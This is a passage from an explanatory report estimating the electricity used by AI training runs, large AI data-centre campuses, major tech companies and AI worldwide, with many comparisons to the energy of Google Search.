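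Data from OpenRouter suggest long queries are already common among software developers. Oviedo and colleagues say long queries generate roughly half of the tokens on OpenRouter, and they chose their 10% scenario partly to match this. The Climate Brink cites an Anthropic report in which 97% of use through the company's developer interface was mostly automated. Developers are more likely than the general public to use agents, so neither the OpenRouter share nor the 97% figure applies to everyone who uses AI.

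Judging by the published logs, each step of an agent's work also seems to have become larger. In Couch's median session in January, a call handled about 25,000 tokens. The average was about 230,000 tokens per call in Hausfather's summer records, 267,000 in the engineer's, and 254,000 in the *WFDB-x* project in October. These people did different work, so their logs can't be used to calculate a reliable growth rate, but the models Couch used in January could not have handled the later averages because they could hold at most 200,000 tokens.

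## Electricity used to train frontier models and to run the largest AI campuses

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 310 GWh of electricity. That is 20–30% of what Google Search probably uses in a year (1.1–1.5 TWh). The experiments and failed runs behind a large model usually take several times as much computing as the final run. A one-gigawatt AI campus uses 5–7 TWh a year, more than either Grok 4's training or a year of Google Search. Up to three sites had reached that size by November 2026.

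### The training formula

The electricity used by a training run is:

training energy = number of accelerators × average power of each × server and network overhead × PUE × hours

Some developers publish the chip-hours for a training run, which are the number of accelerators multiplied by the hours they ran. A run of 1,000 chips for 44 days uses about the same amount of electricity as a run of 2,000 chips for 22 days, because both take about 1.05 million chip-hours.

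The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, used that many chip-hours to pretrain the larger of its two Olmo 3 models, which has 32 billion parameters. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, give the other inputs:

- The researchers measured the power of the GPUs, Nvidia H100s, several times a second. Their totals imply an average of about 650 watts each, close to the chip's maximum of 700.
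- The rest of the server and the network multiply this by 1.74, giving about 1,130 watts.
- A PUE of 1.2 raises it to about 1,355 watts.
- Over 1.05 million hours, that comes to 1.42 GWh.

The overhead of 1.74 is the weakest input. It comes from Epoch AI, which derived it from a newer type of Nvidia server. Epoch AI used 2.03 for Grok 4, and that value would raise the Olmo 3 result by 17%.

Most leading companies don't publish chip-hours, so outsiders often work them out from the amount of arithmetic in the run:

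chip-hours = total operations ÷ (chip's maximum operations per second × share of the maximum achieved × 3,600)

Training a recent frontier model (one of the largest of its time) takes around 10²⁶ operations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). An H100 chip can in theory do 989 trillion operations a second, and training runs typically achieve 30–40% of that, so the run would need 70–94 million chip-hours. At the 1,355 watts per chip in the Olmo 3 example, it would use 95–127 GWh. Newer chips would use less because they do more arithmetic per watt-hour.

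### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 1.3 GWh. Five years after GPT-3, pretraining Olmo 3 used about the same amount, which by then was small for a training run.

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper written with Epoch AI, lists a cluster power of 22 MW and a reported training time of 90 to 100 days for GPT-4. The 22 MW is a peak. If average power was three quarters of that, which Epoch AI considers typical for training, the run used 36–40 GWh.

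Meta's *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) reports 5.0 million H100-hours of training for Llama 4 Scout and 2.38 million for Llama 4 Maverick. At the same power per chip as Olmo 3's training, the two together would have used about 10 GWh.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used about 310 GWh, using the same formula with much larger numbers. It multiplies 246 million H100-hours by the chip's maximum of 700 watts, by 2.03 for other equipment, by a PUE of 1.2 and by 0.75 for average load. The chip-hours are the uncertain input, because Epoch AI inferred them from xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague, and from an assumption about how much more computing Grok 4 took than Grok 3.

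EPRI estimates that training Grok 3 took roughly 4 × 10²⁶ operations. By the arithmetic method, that would take 380–510 GWh on H100s, more than Epoch AI's estimate of 310 GWh for Grok 4, a later and larger model. xAI may have used a faster number format or kept its chips busier than usual. It has not published the chip-hours, so the 310 GWh estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5.

Ostrovsky compares the 310 GWh used to train Grok 4 with the yearly energy use of a town of 4,000 Americans. The town's figure includes its share of all the energy the country uses, including fuel for cars, heating and industry. Ostrovsky puts household use alone at around 29 kWh a day, and at that rate 310 GWh would supply about 29,000 homes for a year.

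The growth has come from larger computations, partly offset by better chips and longer runs. EPRI expresses the relationship as a division:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

Computation for frontier training runs is growing fourfold a year, run durations by 26% and efficiency by 40%. At these rates, the power a run draws grows about 2.3-fold a year and the energy it uses about 2.9-fold. Energy grows faster because longer runs reduce the power needed but not the total electricity used. The estimates rose about 2.5-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

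DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training computation, and EPRI estimates that its training drew around 3 MW. But EPRI notes that every large US cloud company announced higher AI spending for 2025 after DeepSeek's success, so more efficient training has not yet led companies to train less.

EPRI forecasts that the largest training runs will draw 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030, although it doubts that companies can reach the upper end. In August 2026 the largest known run still drew just over 100 MW, according to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, a chart of Epoch AI's data. If the largest runs had grown at EPRI's forecast rate from 100 MW in early 2025, they would have reached 330–490 MW by then. Companies now have sites that could support runs of that size, so the most likely explanation is that they have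 stopped publishing enough for outsiders to estimate their biggest runs.

### Experiments, failed runs and data generation

The figures above cover only the final runs that produced released models. Before a final run, developers test different mixtures of data and settings on smaller models, and some attempts fail. They also use existing models to write training material for the new one.

Morrison and colleagues have published the most detailed breakdown, for both sizes of Olmo 3. The table gives the energy they report for the final runs. The other two amounts are calculated from their reported emissions, using their rate of 0.332 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour.

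| Part of the work | Electricity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.9 GWh | 16% |
| Experiments, failed runs and other development | 8.3 GWh | 68% |
| Generating training data | 2.0 GWh | 17% |
| Total | 12.3 GWh | |

Counting only the final runs would miss five sixths of the electricity. The same research group had earlier found that development took about half of the computing for a set of simpler models. For Olmo 3, that share rose to 82%, excluding data generation, mainly because training now has more stages and each needs its own experiments. Final runs took about a third of the GPU time in pretraining, but less than a tenth in the later stages.

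One of those later stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process rewards correct answers. Attempts by Olmo 3's reasoning version averaged over 10,000 tokens. As a result, the later training specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 98 MWh, 17 times as much as for the version that answers directly, but only 7% of the energy used for pretraining. This percentage will be higher for companies that do more reinforcement learning.

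The figures are similar for Apertus, another open model, which was developed in Switzerland. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 2 million GPU-hours for the logged production runs, out of 9 million allocated to the whole project. This corresponds to 1.1 GWh out of about 5 GWh. These energy figures cover only the chip modules and would be higher if they included cooling and other equipment. The logged runs account for 22% of the total, which slightly underestimates the final runs' share because the logs omit the later stages of training.

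Commercial companies don't publish energy breakdowns, but a few financial figures are available. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate what share of research computing budgets went to final runs:

- OpenAI: 9.6% of about $5 billion in 2024
- Z.ai: 12.3% of $216 million
- MiniMax: 22.6% of $141 million

The Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. MiniMax's percentage is the least certain, because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model that the company has said little about.

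Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments, so a dollar spent on experiments may use less electricity than a dollar spent on final training. The difference was small for Olmo 3, where development took 82% of GPU-hours and 81% of GPU energy.

Applying the three companies' percentages to Grok 4 gives a total of 1.4–3.2 TWh for its development. The upper end is too high, because Colossus, the Memphis data centre where xAI trained the model, could have used at most 2.6 TWh in a full year at the 300 MW capacity it had by May 2025. The final run may have accounted for a larger share of the total at xAI than at OpenAI. Even 1.4 TWh is about as much electricity as Google searches use in a year.

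### A training run and a year of searches

A run that averages 100 MW for 100 days uses 240 GWh, or 0.24 TWh. That is about a fifth of the low estimate for a year of Google searches, 1.1 TWh, and 16% of the estimate based on Google's own search count, 1.5 TWh. At 1.5 TWh a year, Search uses about 4.1 GWh a day, so a training run can also be expressed in days of searching:

| Training | Electricity | Equivalent time of Google searches |
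|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.3 GWh | 8 hours |
| Olmo 3, pretraining of the larger model | 1.4 GWh | 8 hours |
| Llama 4, two models | 10 GWh | 2 days |
| Olmo 3, including all development | 12 GWh | 3 days |
| GPT-4 | 36–40 GWh | 9–10 days |
| A run averaging 100 MW for 100 days | 240 GWh | 58 days |
| Grok 4 | 310 GWh | 75 days |

These times assume the old figure of 0.3 Wh per search. Training Grok 4 used as much electricity as about three weeks of Google searches if a search now uses 1 Wh, or more than seven months of them if it uses 0.1 Wh.

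The electricity used by today's largest training runs may be closer to what Google Search uses in a year. EPRI's forecast for August 2026 implies a cluster of 330–490 MW, which would use 0.6–0.9 TWh in 100 days at three quarters of its capacity. That is 40–80% of the estimate for a year of Google Search, but no developer has confirmed a training run of this size.

A company trains each model once, while Search uses electricity every year. But companies keep training new models, and several do so at the same time. EPRI cites a forecast that in 2030 all training runs together could use about five times as much computation as the largest single run. If a similar ratio held in a year when the largest run was the size of Grok 4's, that year's final training runs would use around 1.5 TWh, the same as Search.

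### Sites that have reached a gigawatt

A campus is a group of data-centre buildings on one site. Whether a campus has reached a gigawatt depends on which equipment is counted. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by the power available to their computing equipment, excluding cooling. By that measure, only one site had passed a gigawatt by November 2026.

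Total site power is higher than computing power. Epoch AI normally estimates it by multiplying computing power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for other operators. The last column of the table uses these factors and gives a range where it is unclear which one applies.

| Site | Owner | Users | Computing equipment | Whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | about 1,240 MW |
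| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 946 MW | 1,140–1,320 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 990–1,150 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI | 636 MW | about 760 MW |

Colossus 2 has probably passed a gigawatt, including cooling, and Abilene is at or near that level. In August 2025, EPRI listed a plan for Abilene to reach 1.2 GW in 2026, so construction there is roughly on schedule.

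New Carlisle has the highest power capacity but ranks third in computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, its chips are equivalent to 818,000 H100s, compared with 1.1 million at Colossus 2 and 1.0 million at Abilene.

The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The largest project in Epoch AI's ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW of power for computing when it is finished in 2028. Four others are due to reach 1,500–1,900 MW by then. All five sites are already under construction, but the plans may change. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of the Wisconsin site in January 2025.

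### How outsiders estimate a site's power

Operators sometimes announce the capacity of a campus but rarely say how much of it is running on a given date. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports and company announcements, then looks in satellite images for the cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation that distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Images taken over several months also show when each building got its roof and cooling units.

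Epoch AI converts the number and size of the cooling units to power in two steps:

computing power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total site power = computing power × peak PUE

The division is needed because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. Peak PUE is the ratio of total capacity to computing capacity. It is usually higher than the yearly average PUE because cooling must handle the hottest summer days.

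At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit for the building converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

Air-quality permits provide a separate check. Operators need them because backup generators usually run on diesel, and the permits list the number of generators and how much power each can produce. The generators can often power the whole site, but this is becoming less common at the largest sites. When the number and type of chips are known, Epoch AI can also multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip, which is more reliable than counting fans.

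For Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW for each building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Most sites have fewer sources. An error of up to a factor of 1.4, which covers 80% of cases, would put New Carlisle's computing equipment anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW. Epoch AI can't use its cooling model on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, so estimates for them have to rely on permits, chip numbers or company statements.

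Misidentifying equipment can cause large errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled units at Fairwater Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Estimates for other sites have apparently changed too. In its list of record holders, Epoch AI puts Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio at the equivalent of 760,000 H100s in May 2026, yet the site was missing from the top five in late November, when the fifth-largest site had the equivalent of 637,000. Epoch AI must have lowered the estimate or changed what it counts as part of the site.

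The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies but doesn't make it public. Outsiders therefore can't fully repeat either group's work, although they can check Epoch AI's results against the permits.

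### A gigawatt campus and a year of searches

A site's average draw is below its capacity because of idle time and maintenance, and because cooling rarely runs at its summer peak. The load also changes quickly, because thousands of chips in a training run calculate together and then wait while they exchange results. The IEA says the server load at AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second, and operators are installing batteries to smooth the demand.

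A 1 GW site that runs at an average of 80% of its capacity draws 800 MW on average. Over a year (8,760 hours), it uses 7.0 TWh, about five to six times the estimated electricity use of a year of Google searches. The table also includes lower loads because 80% is the top of the range that Epoch AI considers typical.

| Average load | Electricity in a year | Compared with 1.5 TWh for Search | Compared with 1.1 TWh for Search |
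|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.3 TWh | 3.5 times | 4.8 times |
| 70% | 6.1 TWh | 4.1 times | 5.6 times |
| 80% | 7.0 TWh | 4.7 times | 6.4 times |

The comparison depends more on the energy used per search than on the campus's load. At 80% load, the campus uses 1.4 times as much electricity as Search if each search uses 1 Wh, which adds up to 5 TWh a year, and 14 times as much if each search uses 0.1 Wh.

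Estimates of a site's electricity use also depend on whether the capacity figure includes cooling. New Carlisle's 1,037 MW figure excludes it. With a total capacity of about 1,240 MW, the site would use 6.5–8.7 TWh a year at 60–80% load. At 70% load it would draw about 870 MW, slightly more than the city of San Diego's average of 800 MW.

These amounts are for a full year at the capacity reached in November 2026. The sites used less in 2026 because they were still growing. New Carlisle's computing capacity, for example, rose by about three quarters between December 2025 and November 2026.

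### Training and inference on the same campus

The largest campuses do not use all their electricity for training, although companies often present them as places to train future models. At 80% load, a 1 GW site uses 19 GWh a day, so a training run as large as Grok 4's would use only 16 days of its electricity. The chips are too expensive to leave idle for the rest of the year, so operators use them for larger runs, experiments and answering users' requests.

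According to EPRI, Amazon's full New Carlisle campus could support a single enormous training run, but Amazon may use it for smaller models or inference if runs of that size prove unnecessary. A site's use can also change. xAI built the first Colossus to train Grok, and Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as its user. A single run may also use several sites, as when Google trained Gemini 1.5 in data centres in more than one metropolitan area.

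Company-wide figures give some idea of the split between training and inference, though none is for a particular campus. According to EPRI, OpenAI's projected 2024 budget included $3 billion for training models, $2 billion for inference and $1 billion for research computing. Google reported in 2022 that inference had used 60% of its machine-learning energy over the previous three years, and Facebook put inference at 70% of its AI power capacity the same year. Both figures are from before chatbots became popular. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, including staff.

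Metering every server still wouldn't cleanly separate training from inference, because during reinforcement learning most of the chips are generating answers, just as they do for users. Generating answers used 87% of the energy in the later training specific to Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, and Morrison and colleagues describe it as functionally identical to running a large commercial service.

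## Electricity use of whole companies and of AI worldwide

Google used 43.6 TWh of electricity in 2025, about 30–40 times the estimate for a year of Google searches. Company totals are fairly reliable because they come mostly from meters and bills, but they rarely show what the electricity was for. World totals for AI are estimates. Data centres with large numbers of AI chips used roughly 150 TWh worldwide in 2025.

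### Google in 2025

Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* sets out the 2025 figures for Google's parent company, Alphabet:

| Use | Electricity | Average draw |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 42.42 TWh | 4.84 GW |
| Offices and other facilities | 1.17 TWh | 0.13 GW |
| Total | 43.59 TWh | 4.98 GW |

Alphabet takes most of its data from utility bills, invoices and meter readings, and estimates missing values from building floor area. Ernst & Young gave the figures limited assurance, which means the firm made inquiries and looked for signs of serious error but did not do a full audit.

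The total excludes users' devices and the networks that connect them to Google. It also seems to exclude cooling in buildings where Google rents space for its computers, because Alphabet reports the emissions from that cooling separately. Google's true consumption is therefore probably slightly higher than the total.

Google's data centres used 11.8 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, an increase of almost 39%, according to New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026). Google's chief sustainability officer, Brandt (2026), writes in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that the whole company's electricity use grew by 37%, the largest load growth in its history.

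Google's figure for its data centres' electricity use in 2024 appears to have changed slightly. TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before* gives 30.8 TWh, the figure Google first published, from which use rose by 11.6 TWh. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) puts the growth at 38.4%, which implies a 2024 figure of about 30.6 TWh. Google may have revised the 2024 figure when it changed how it treats cooling at rented sites.

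For comparison, New Project Media reports that New Zealand used 43.3 TWh in 2025 and Denmark used 40.7 TWh. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's total was 3.5 times its 2019 level. The total was also about 19 times the 2.3 TWh that Google disclosed for 2010.

Growth in Google's data-centre electricity consumption has also sped up, from 17% in 2023 to 27% in 2024 and 38% in 2025. The climate writer Joshi (2026) describes this growth as exponential in *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*. It was faster than exponential over these three years, because exponential growth would have kept the yearly percentage constant.

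Three years are too few to support a forecast, however. If their electricity use kept growing at 38% a year, Google's data centres would use about 215 TWh in 2030, more than a fifth of what the IEA projects for all the world's data centres. S&P Global expects much slower growth, with Google's data-centre capacity rising just over 55% by 2030.

### Search's share of Google's electricity

Search uses an estimated 1.1–1.5 TWh a year, about 3% of what Google's data centres used in 2025. The data centres' electricity use rose by 11.8 TWh in a single year, 8 to 11 times the estimated annual total for Search.

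This estimate of search's share of Google's electricity use relies on the old figure of 0.3 Wh per search. With 5 trillion searches a year, the share would be about 1% if a search now uses 0.1 Wh and 12% if it uses 1 Wh. Adding an AI answer to every 0.3 Wh search would bring the total to 2.7 TWh, or 6%, if each answer uses as much electricity as Google reports for a median Gemini prompt. In each case, most of Google's electricity goes to uses other than search.

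Search as a business probably uses more than 3%. Google did not say whether its 2009 figure included choosing the advertisements on the results page, and the figure cannot have included training the AI models that now rank pages and write answers.

Search's share of Google's electricity use was larger in the early 2010s, between 5% and 16%. It has fallen, even though people now search more, because the rest of Google grew much faster.

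### AI's share of Google's electricity

Google doesn't publish how much of its electricity goes to AI, Search, YouTube, advertising or cloud computing. Alphabet does report data centres separately from offices and gives totals by region, with North America accounting for 74%.

Google's *2025 Environmental Report* says the 27% increase in 2024 was not "solely driven by AI" and also names Google Cloud, Search and YouTube as causes. A year later, Brandt put more emphasis on AI, writing that Google's AI infrastructure is growing faster than the grid is moving to clean power. Joshi thinks generative AI almost certainly caused the 2025 increase. He is probably right about most of it, because no other Google service is known to have expanded so suddenly, but nobody outside the company can check this.

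The only published figures for machine learning's share of Google's energy use are several years old. In 2022, David Patterson and colleagues at Google reported that machine learning used 10–15% of the company's energy each year from 2019 to 2021. Google used 18.3 TWh in 2021, so machine learning used about 1.8–2.7 TWh that year. That was already more than the estimate for Search, although the two overlap because Search used machine learning to rank results.

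These figures allow a rough calculation of AI's share in 2025:

- In 2021, everything except machine learning used 15.6–16.5 TWh.
- If that amount had stayed the same, AI would have used the remaining 27–28 TWh in 2025, or 62–64% of Google's total.
- If everything else had grown by 10% a year, it would have reached 23–24 TWh, leaving 19–21 TWh for AI, or 45–48%.

The first result is close to an upper limit, because Google says its other services have grown. The 10% in the second result is only an illustration. AI probably accounts for a large part of Google's electricity use today, but the data aren't enough to determine whether it is more than half.

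Google's total also includes the electricity its cloud customers use to train and run their own models on computers they rent from Google. Even an exact figure for the AI part of that total would therefore include more than the electricity used by Gemini and Google's other AI products.

### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Netflix

Microsoft used 37.0 TWh of electricity in the year to June 2025, up 24% from 29.8 TWh the year before, according to its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). In the year to June 2020 it used 10.8 TWh. Over those five years, its electricity use per million dollars of revenue rose from 75 to 131 MWh.

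Data centres that Microsoft owns used 16 TWh, or about 43% of the company's electricity use, according to S&P Global (2026). Most of the other 21 TWh probably went to data centres it leases, since offices use little by comparison.

Joshi describes Google as now far ahead of Microsoft in electricity use. Part of the gap arises because Microsoft's reporting year ended six months before Google's. If Microsoft's electricity use kept growing at 24% a year, it would have been about 41 TWh in calendar 2025, slightly less than Google's.

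Amazon is harder to assess because it stopped disclosing its electricity use a few years ago. The IEA estimates the electricity use of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, from the company's water data. It estimates that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and Meta together used 110 TWh of electricity in 2024, 20% more than in 2023.

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reported about 18 TWh for 2024. Subtracting the figures for Meta, Google (30.8 TWh) and Microsoft (29.8 TWh) from the IEA's total leaves about 31 TWh for Amazon. This figure is rough because water use per unit of electricity varies with the climate and the type of cooling, and the companies' reporting years differ.

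Streaming companies use far less electricity in their data centres. Netflix reported about 0.45 TWh for 2019, including the cloud computing it bought from Amazon and the servers that deliver its videos. Like Google's total, this figure excludes viewers' televisions and internet connections. Netflix has grown since 2019.

The last column of the table compares each total with 1.5 TWh for Google Search.

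| Company | Period | Electricity | Compared with Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2025 | 43.6 TWh | 29 times |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 37.0 TWh | 25 times |
| Amazon Web Services (estimate) | 2024 | about 31 TWh | about 21 times |
| Meta | 2024 | about 18 TWh | 12 times |
| Netflix | 2019 | 0.45 TWh | 0.3 times |

The four largest companies used just over a quarter of the 415 TWh that the IEA estimates for all data centres in 2024. The rest went to other cloud companies, banks, governments, telephone companies and many smaller operators.

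### OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI

Companies that specialise in AI models tend to describe their size in gigawatts of computing capacity. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's capacity at about 1.9 GW in 2025, up from 0.6 GW in 2024 and 0.2 GW in 2023. At an average load of 70%, 1.9 GW of capacity would use 11.7 TWh a year, about eight times the estimate for Google Search. OpenAI probably used less than that in 2025, because it added much of the capacity during the year. If the 1.9 GW excludes cooling, annual use at that capacity would be higher.

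Epoch AI's estimates for single campuses give a rough idea of how much electricity Anthropic and SpaceXAI use. At 70% load, the Indiana campus that Anthropic uses would consume about 7.6 TWh a year, and SpaceXAI's second Memphis site, which it shares with Anthropic and others, would consume 7–8 TWh. Anthropic also uses other sites, so its total is larger than the Indiana figure.

Most of this electricity already appears in other companies' totals. OpenAI runs many of its models in Microsoft's and Oracle's data centres, and Anthropic rents computers from Amazon and Google. Adding OpenAI's 11.7 TWh to Microsoft's 37 TWh would count some electricity twice.

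### Three ways to estimate AI's electricity use worldwide

Companies don't report how much electricity they use for AI, so researchers estimate the world total by counting the servers that manufacturers ship, the chips that factories can produce, or the data centres that house them.

The IEA estimates electricity use by counting servers, starting with industry data on past shipments and manufacturers' shipment forecasts for the next five years. Accelerator shipments matter most because accelerators use so much power. A model of this kind adds each year's new servers to those already in use, removes the ones that operators retire, and calculates how much electricity the remaining servers use.

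The method estimates the number of machines well, because few manufacturers make them and analysts follow their sales closely. It is less reliable for how heavily the machines are used. A model based on shipments could also count new servers too early, because operators may store them for months while they wait for a building or a grid connection.

The IEA estimates that all data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, about 70 TWh more than in 2024. It expects AI-focused data centres to use around 465 TWh in 2030, slightly more than three times their 2025 level, which implies that they used about 150 TWh in 2025. Their consumption rose by 50% that year, so they used about 100 TWh in 2024. On these figures, AI-focused data centres accounted for about 50 of the 70 TWh of growth, and consumption by all other data centres rose by about 6%.

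Alex de Vries-Gao, who made the 2023 estimate of 2.9 Wh per ChatGPT request, used chip manufacturing capacity to estimate the power demand of AI hardware in a 2025 paper in *Joule*. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips and joins each processor to its memory in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's packaging capacity therefore limited how many AI chips the world could produce. De Vries-Gao estimated the number of chips from that capacity and multiplied it by the power that each type of chip and its server would draw.

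He calculated that the AI hardware produced in 2023 and 2024 could draw 5.3–9.4 GW, or 46–82 TWh over a year. He expected AI's power demand to reach up to 23 GW by the end of 2025. A full year at 23 GW would use 201 TWh, so AI can't have used that much in 2025 if demand only reached that level in December. If demand rose steadily from 5.3–9.4 GW to 23 GW during the year, it averaged 14–16 GW, and the total was 124–142 TWh. This is close to the IEA's implied figure of 150 TWh.

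His method depends on knowing which part limits production, and that part can change. Packaging held back production in 2025, but the IEA reports that a shortage of high-speed memory had become the main limit by early 2026. An estimate that still assumed TSMC was using all its packaging capacity could be too high.

Epoch AI's database lists 96 large AI sites, which would use about 103–137 TWh a year at typical loads. This total leaves out smaller sites and AI chips in ordinary data centres, so AI systems worldwide must now use more.

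| Method | What the figure covers | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | AI-focused data centres in 2025 | about 150 TWh |
| De Vries-Gao | AI hardware made in 2023 and 2024, over a year | 46–82 TWh |
| De Vries-Gao, with steady growth assumed | AI hardware during 2025 | 124–142 TWh |
| Epoch AI, at 60–80% load | 96 large sites at their late-2026 capacity, over a year | 103–137 TWh |

The three estimates agree on the order of magnitude, but they aren't fully independent because chip makers' sales and specifications influence all of them. At 150 TWh, AI-focused data centres use about 100 times as much electricity as Google Search. The ratio falls to 30 if a search uses 1 Wh and rises to 300 if it uses 0.1 Wh.

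Data centres of all kinds used slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, which puts AI-focused ones at about 0.5%. Air conditioners and fans in buildings used about 2,000 TWh in 2016, by an earlier IEA estimate, or 13 times as much as AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

### Why "AI-focused" differs from "used by AI"

The IEA defines an AI-focused data centre as one with many servers that contain accelerators. Its figure is for sites of this type, so the electricity that AI itself uses could be higher or lower.

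AI-focused sites also use some electricity for other work, because they contain ordinary servers and storage, and customers can rent GPUs for scientific simulations or film rendering. This other work probably accounts for a small share of the electricity, since companies buy expensive accelerators mainly to run AI.

Some AI probably runs outside these sites too. Banks use it to detect fraud, shops to recommend products and social networks to choose which posts to show. Many of these models are small enough to run on ordinary processors or on a few accelerators in a conventional data centre. The IEA notes that AI is spreading through services such as search, recommendations and customer support, so AI data centres will become harder to distinguish from conventional ones. A Google campus that handles Search, YouTube and Gemini in neighbouring halls could be counted as either.

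Estimates also depend on what counts as AI. Google's researchers included all machine learning in their 10–15% figure, even systems that translated text and ranked search results years before ChatGPT. A narrower figure is needed to show how much electricity chatbots and image generators use.

### Projections to 2030

The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. AI-focused sites would use 465 TWh of that, and other data centres would use the remaining 485 TWh, up from about 335 TWh in 2025.

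The projection assumes that AI's growth will slow. Tripling in five years requires growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. If AI-focused sites kept growing at 50% a year, they alone would use over 1,100 TWh in 2030.

The IEA attributes the slowdown to physical limits. Buyers wait two to three years for transformers and around five years for gas turbines, and a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. The memory shortage could last until at least late 2027. Until then, memory factories can supply enough memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year, according to analysts the agency cites. In the IEA's central case, manufacturers ship around 20 GW a year by 2030.

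Planned spending gives a separate check on the central case. The largest cloud companies and some newer ones have announced $715 billion of investment for 2026. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, including the computers, so this money could buy 14–18 GW. At 70% load, that capacity would use 88–110 TWh a year. In the central case, electricity use rises by an average of 93 TWh a year, which is consistent with companies spending at about the 2026 rate. However, some of the money will go to other things, and some of the new capacity won't open for several years.

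The IEA also has three alternative cases. In the Lift-Off Case, people adopt AI faster and suppliers overcome the shortages. In the first version of that case, published in 2025, data-centre consumption triples between 2024 and 2030, to roughly 1,250 TWh. The agency now thinks the shortages make such fast growth less likely before 2030, but sees a greater chance of high growth afterwards. The Headwinds Case has weaker demand and more delays. In the High Efficiency Case, people use AI as much as in the central case, but smaller and better models need less electricity.

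The Berkeley study by Smith and colleagues projects higher use than the IEA does, with 649 TWh in 2030 for the United States alone. The IEA says the country has about half of the world's data-centre capacity and half of announced additions, which would make its share of the IEA's 950 TWh world total about 475 TWh. The Berkeley figure is over a third higher than that. If Berkeley is right about the United States and the rest of the world uses the other 475 TWh, the global total would be about 1,120 TWh.

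Both projections depend heavily on how busy the servers will be. When the Berkeley researchers changed their assumptions about idle power and utilisation, their estimate rose by a fifth for the same number of machines.

Even with this growth, data centres would cause only about a tenth of the increase in the world's electricity demand by 2030. Google points out that industrial motors, air conditioning and electric vehicles would each add more. This is true worldwide, but it can mislead people who live near large sites, because the IEA says data centres already use 20–30% of the electricity in some of the places where they cluster.

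### Earlier forecasts that were too high

People have been predicting rapid growth in computers' electricity use since the 1990s. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the digital economy could take half of the US electricity supply within a decade. Jonathan Koomey estimated that US data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity in 2010. Huber and Mills had also counted home and office computers, but adding these would still have left the total far below half.

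Official forecasts were closer, but some were still too high. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that US data centres could use more than 100 TWh by 2011, up from about 61 TWh in 2006. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later estimated that they used about 70 TWh in 2014. In 2015, Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler expected data centres worldwide to use almost 3,000 TWh by 2030, with a range of about 1,100 to 7,900 TWh. The IEA now projects 950 TWh, which is below the low end of that range.

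These forecasts mostly underestimated gains in efficiency. Eric Masanet and colleagues found in a 2020 *Science* paper that computing in data centres rose more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while the centres' electricity use rose by only 6%. Operators had moved work from small, underused server rooms to large, efficient sites, and each new generation of servers did more work per watt-hour.

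Part of that saving cannot be repeated, because a company can move its software out of an inefficient server room only once. Google, with a PUE of 1.09, also has little left to save on cooling. Data centres' electricity consumption worldwide has more than doubled since 2018, from Masanet's estimate of 205 TWh to the IEA's 485 TWh, although the two estimates used different methods.

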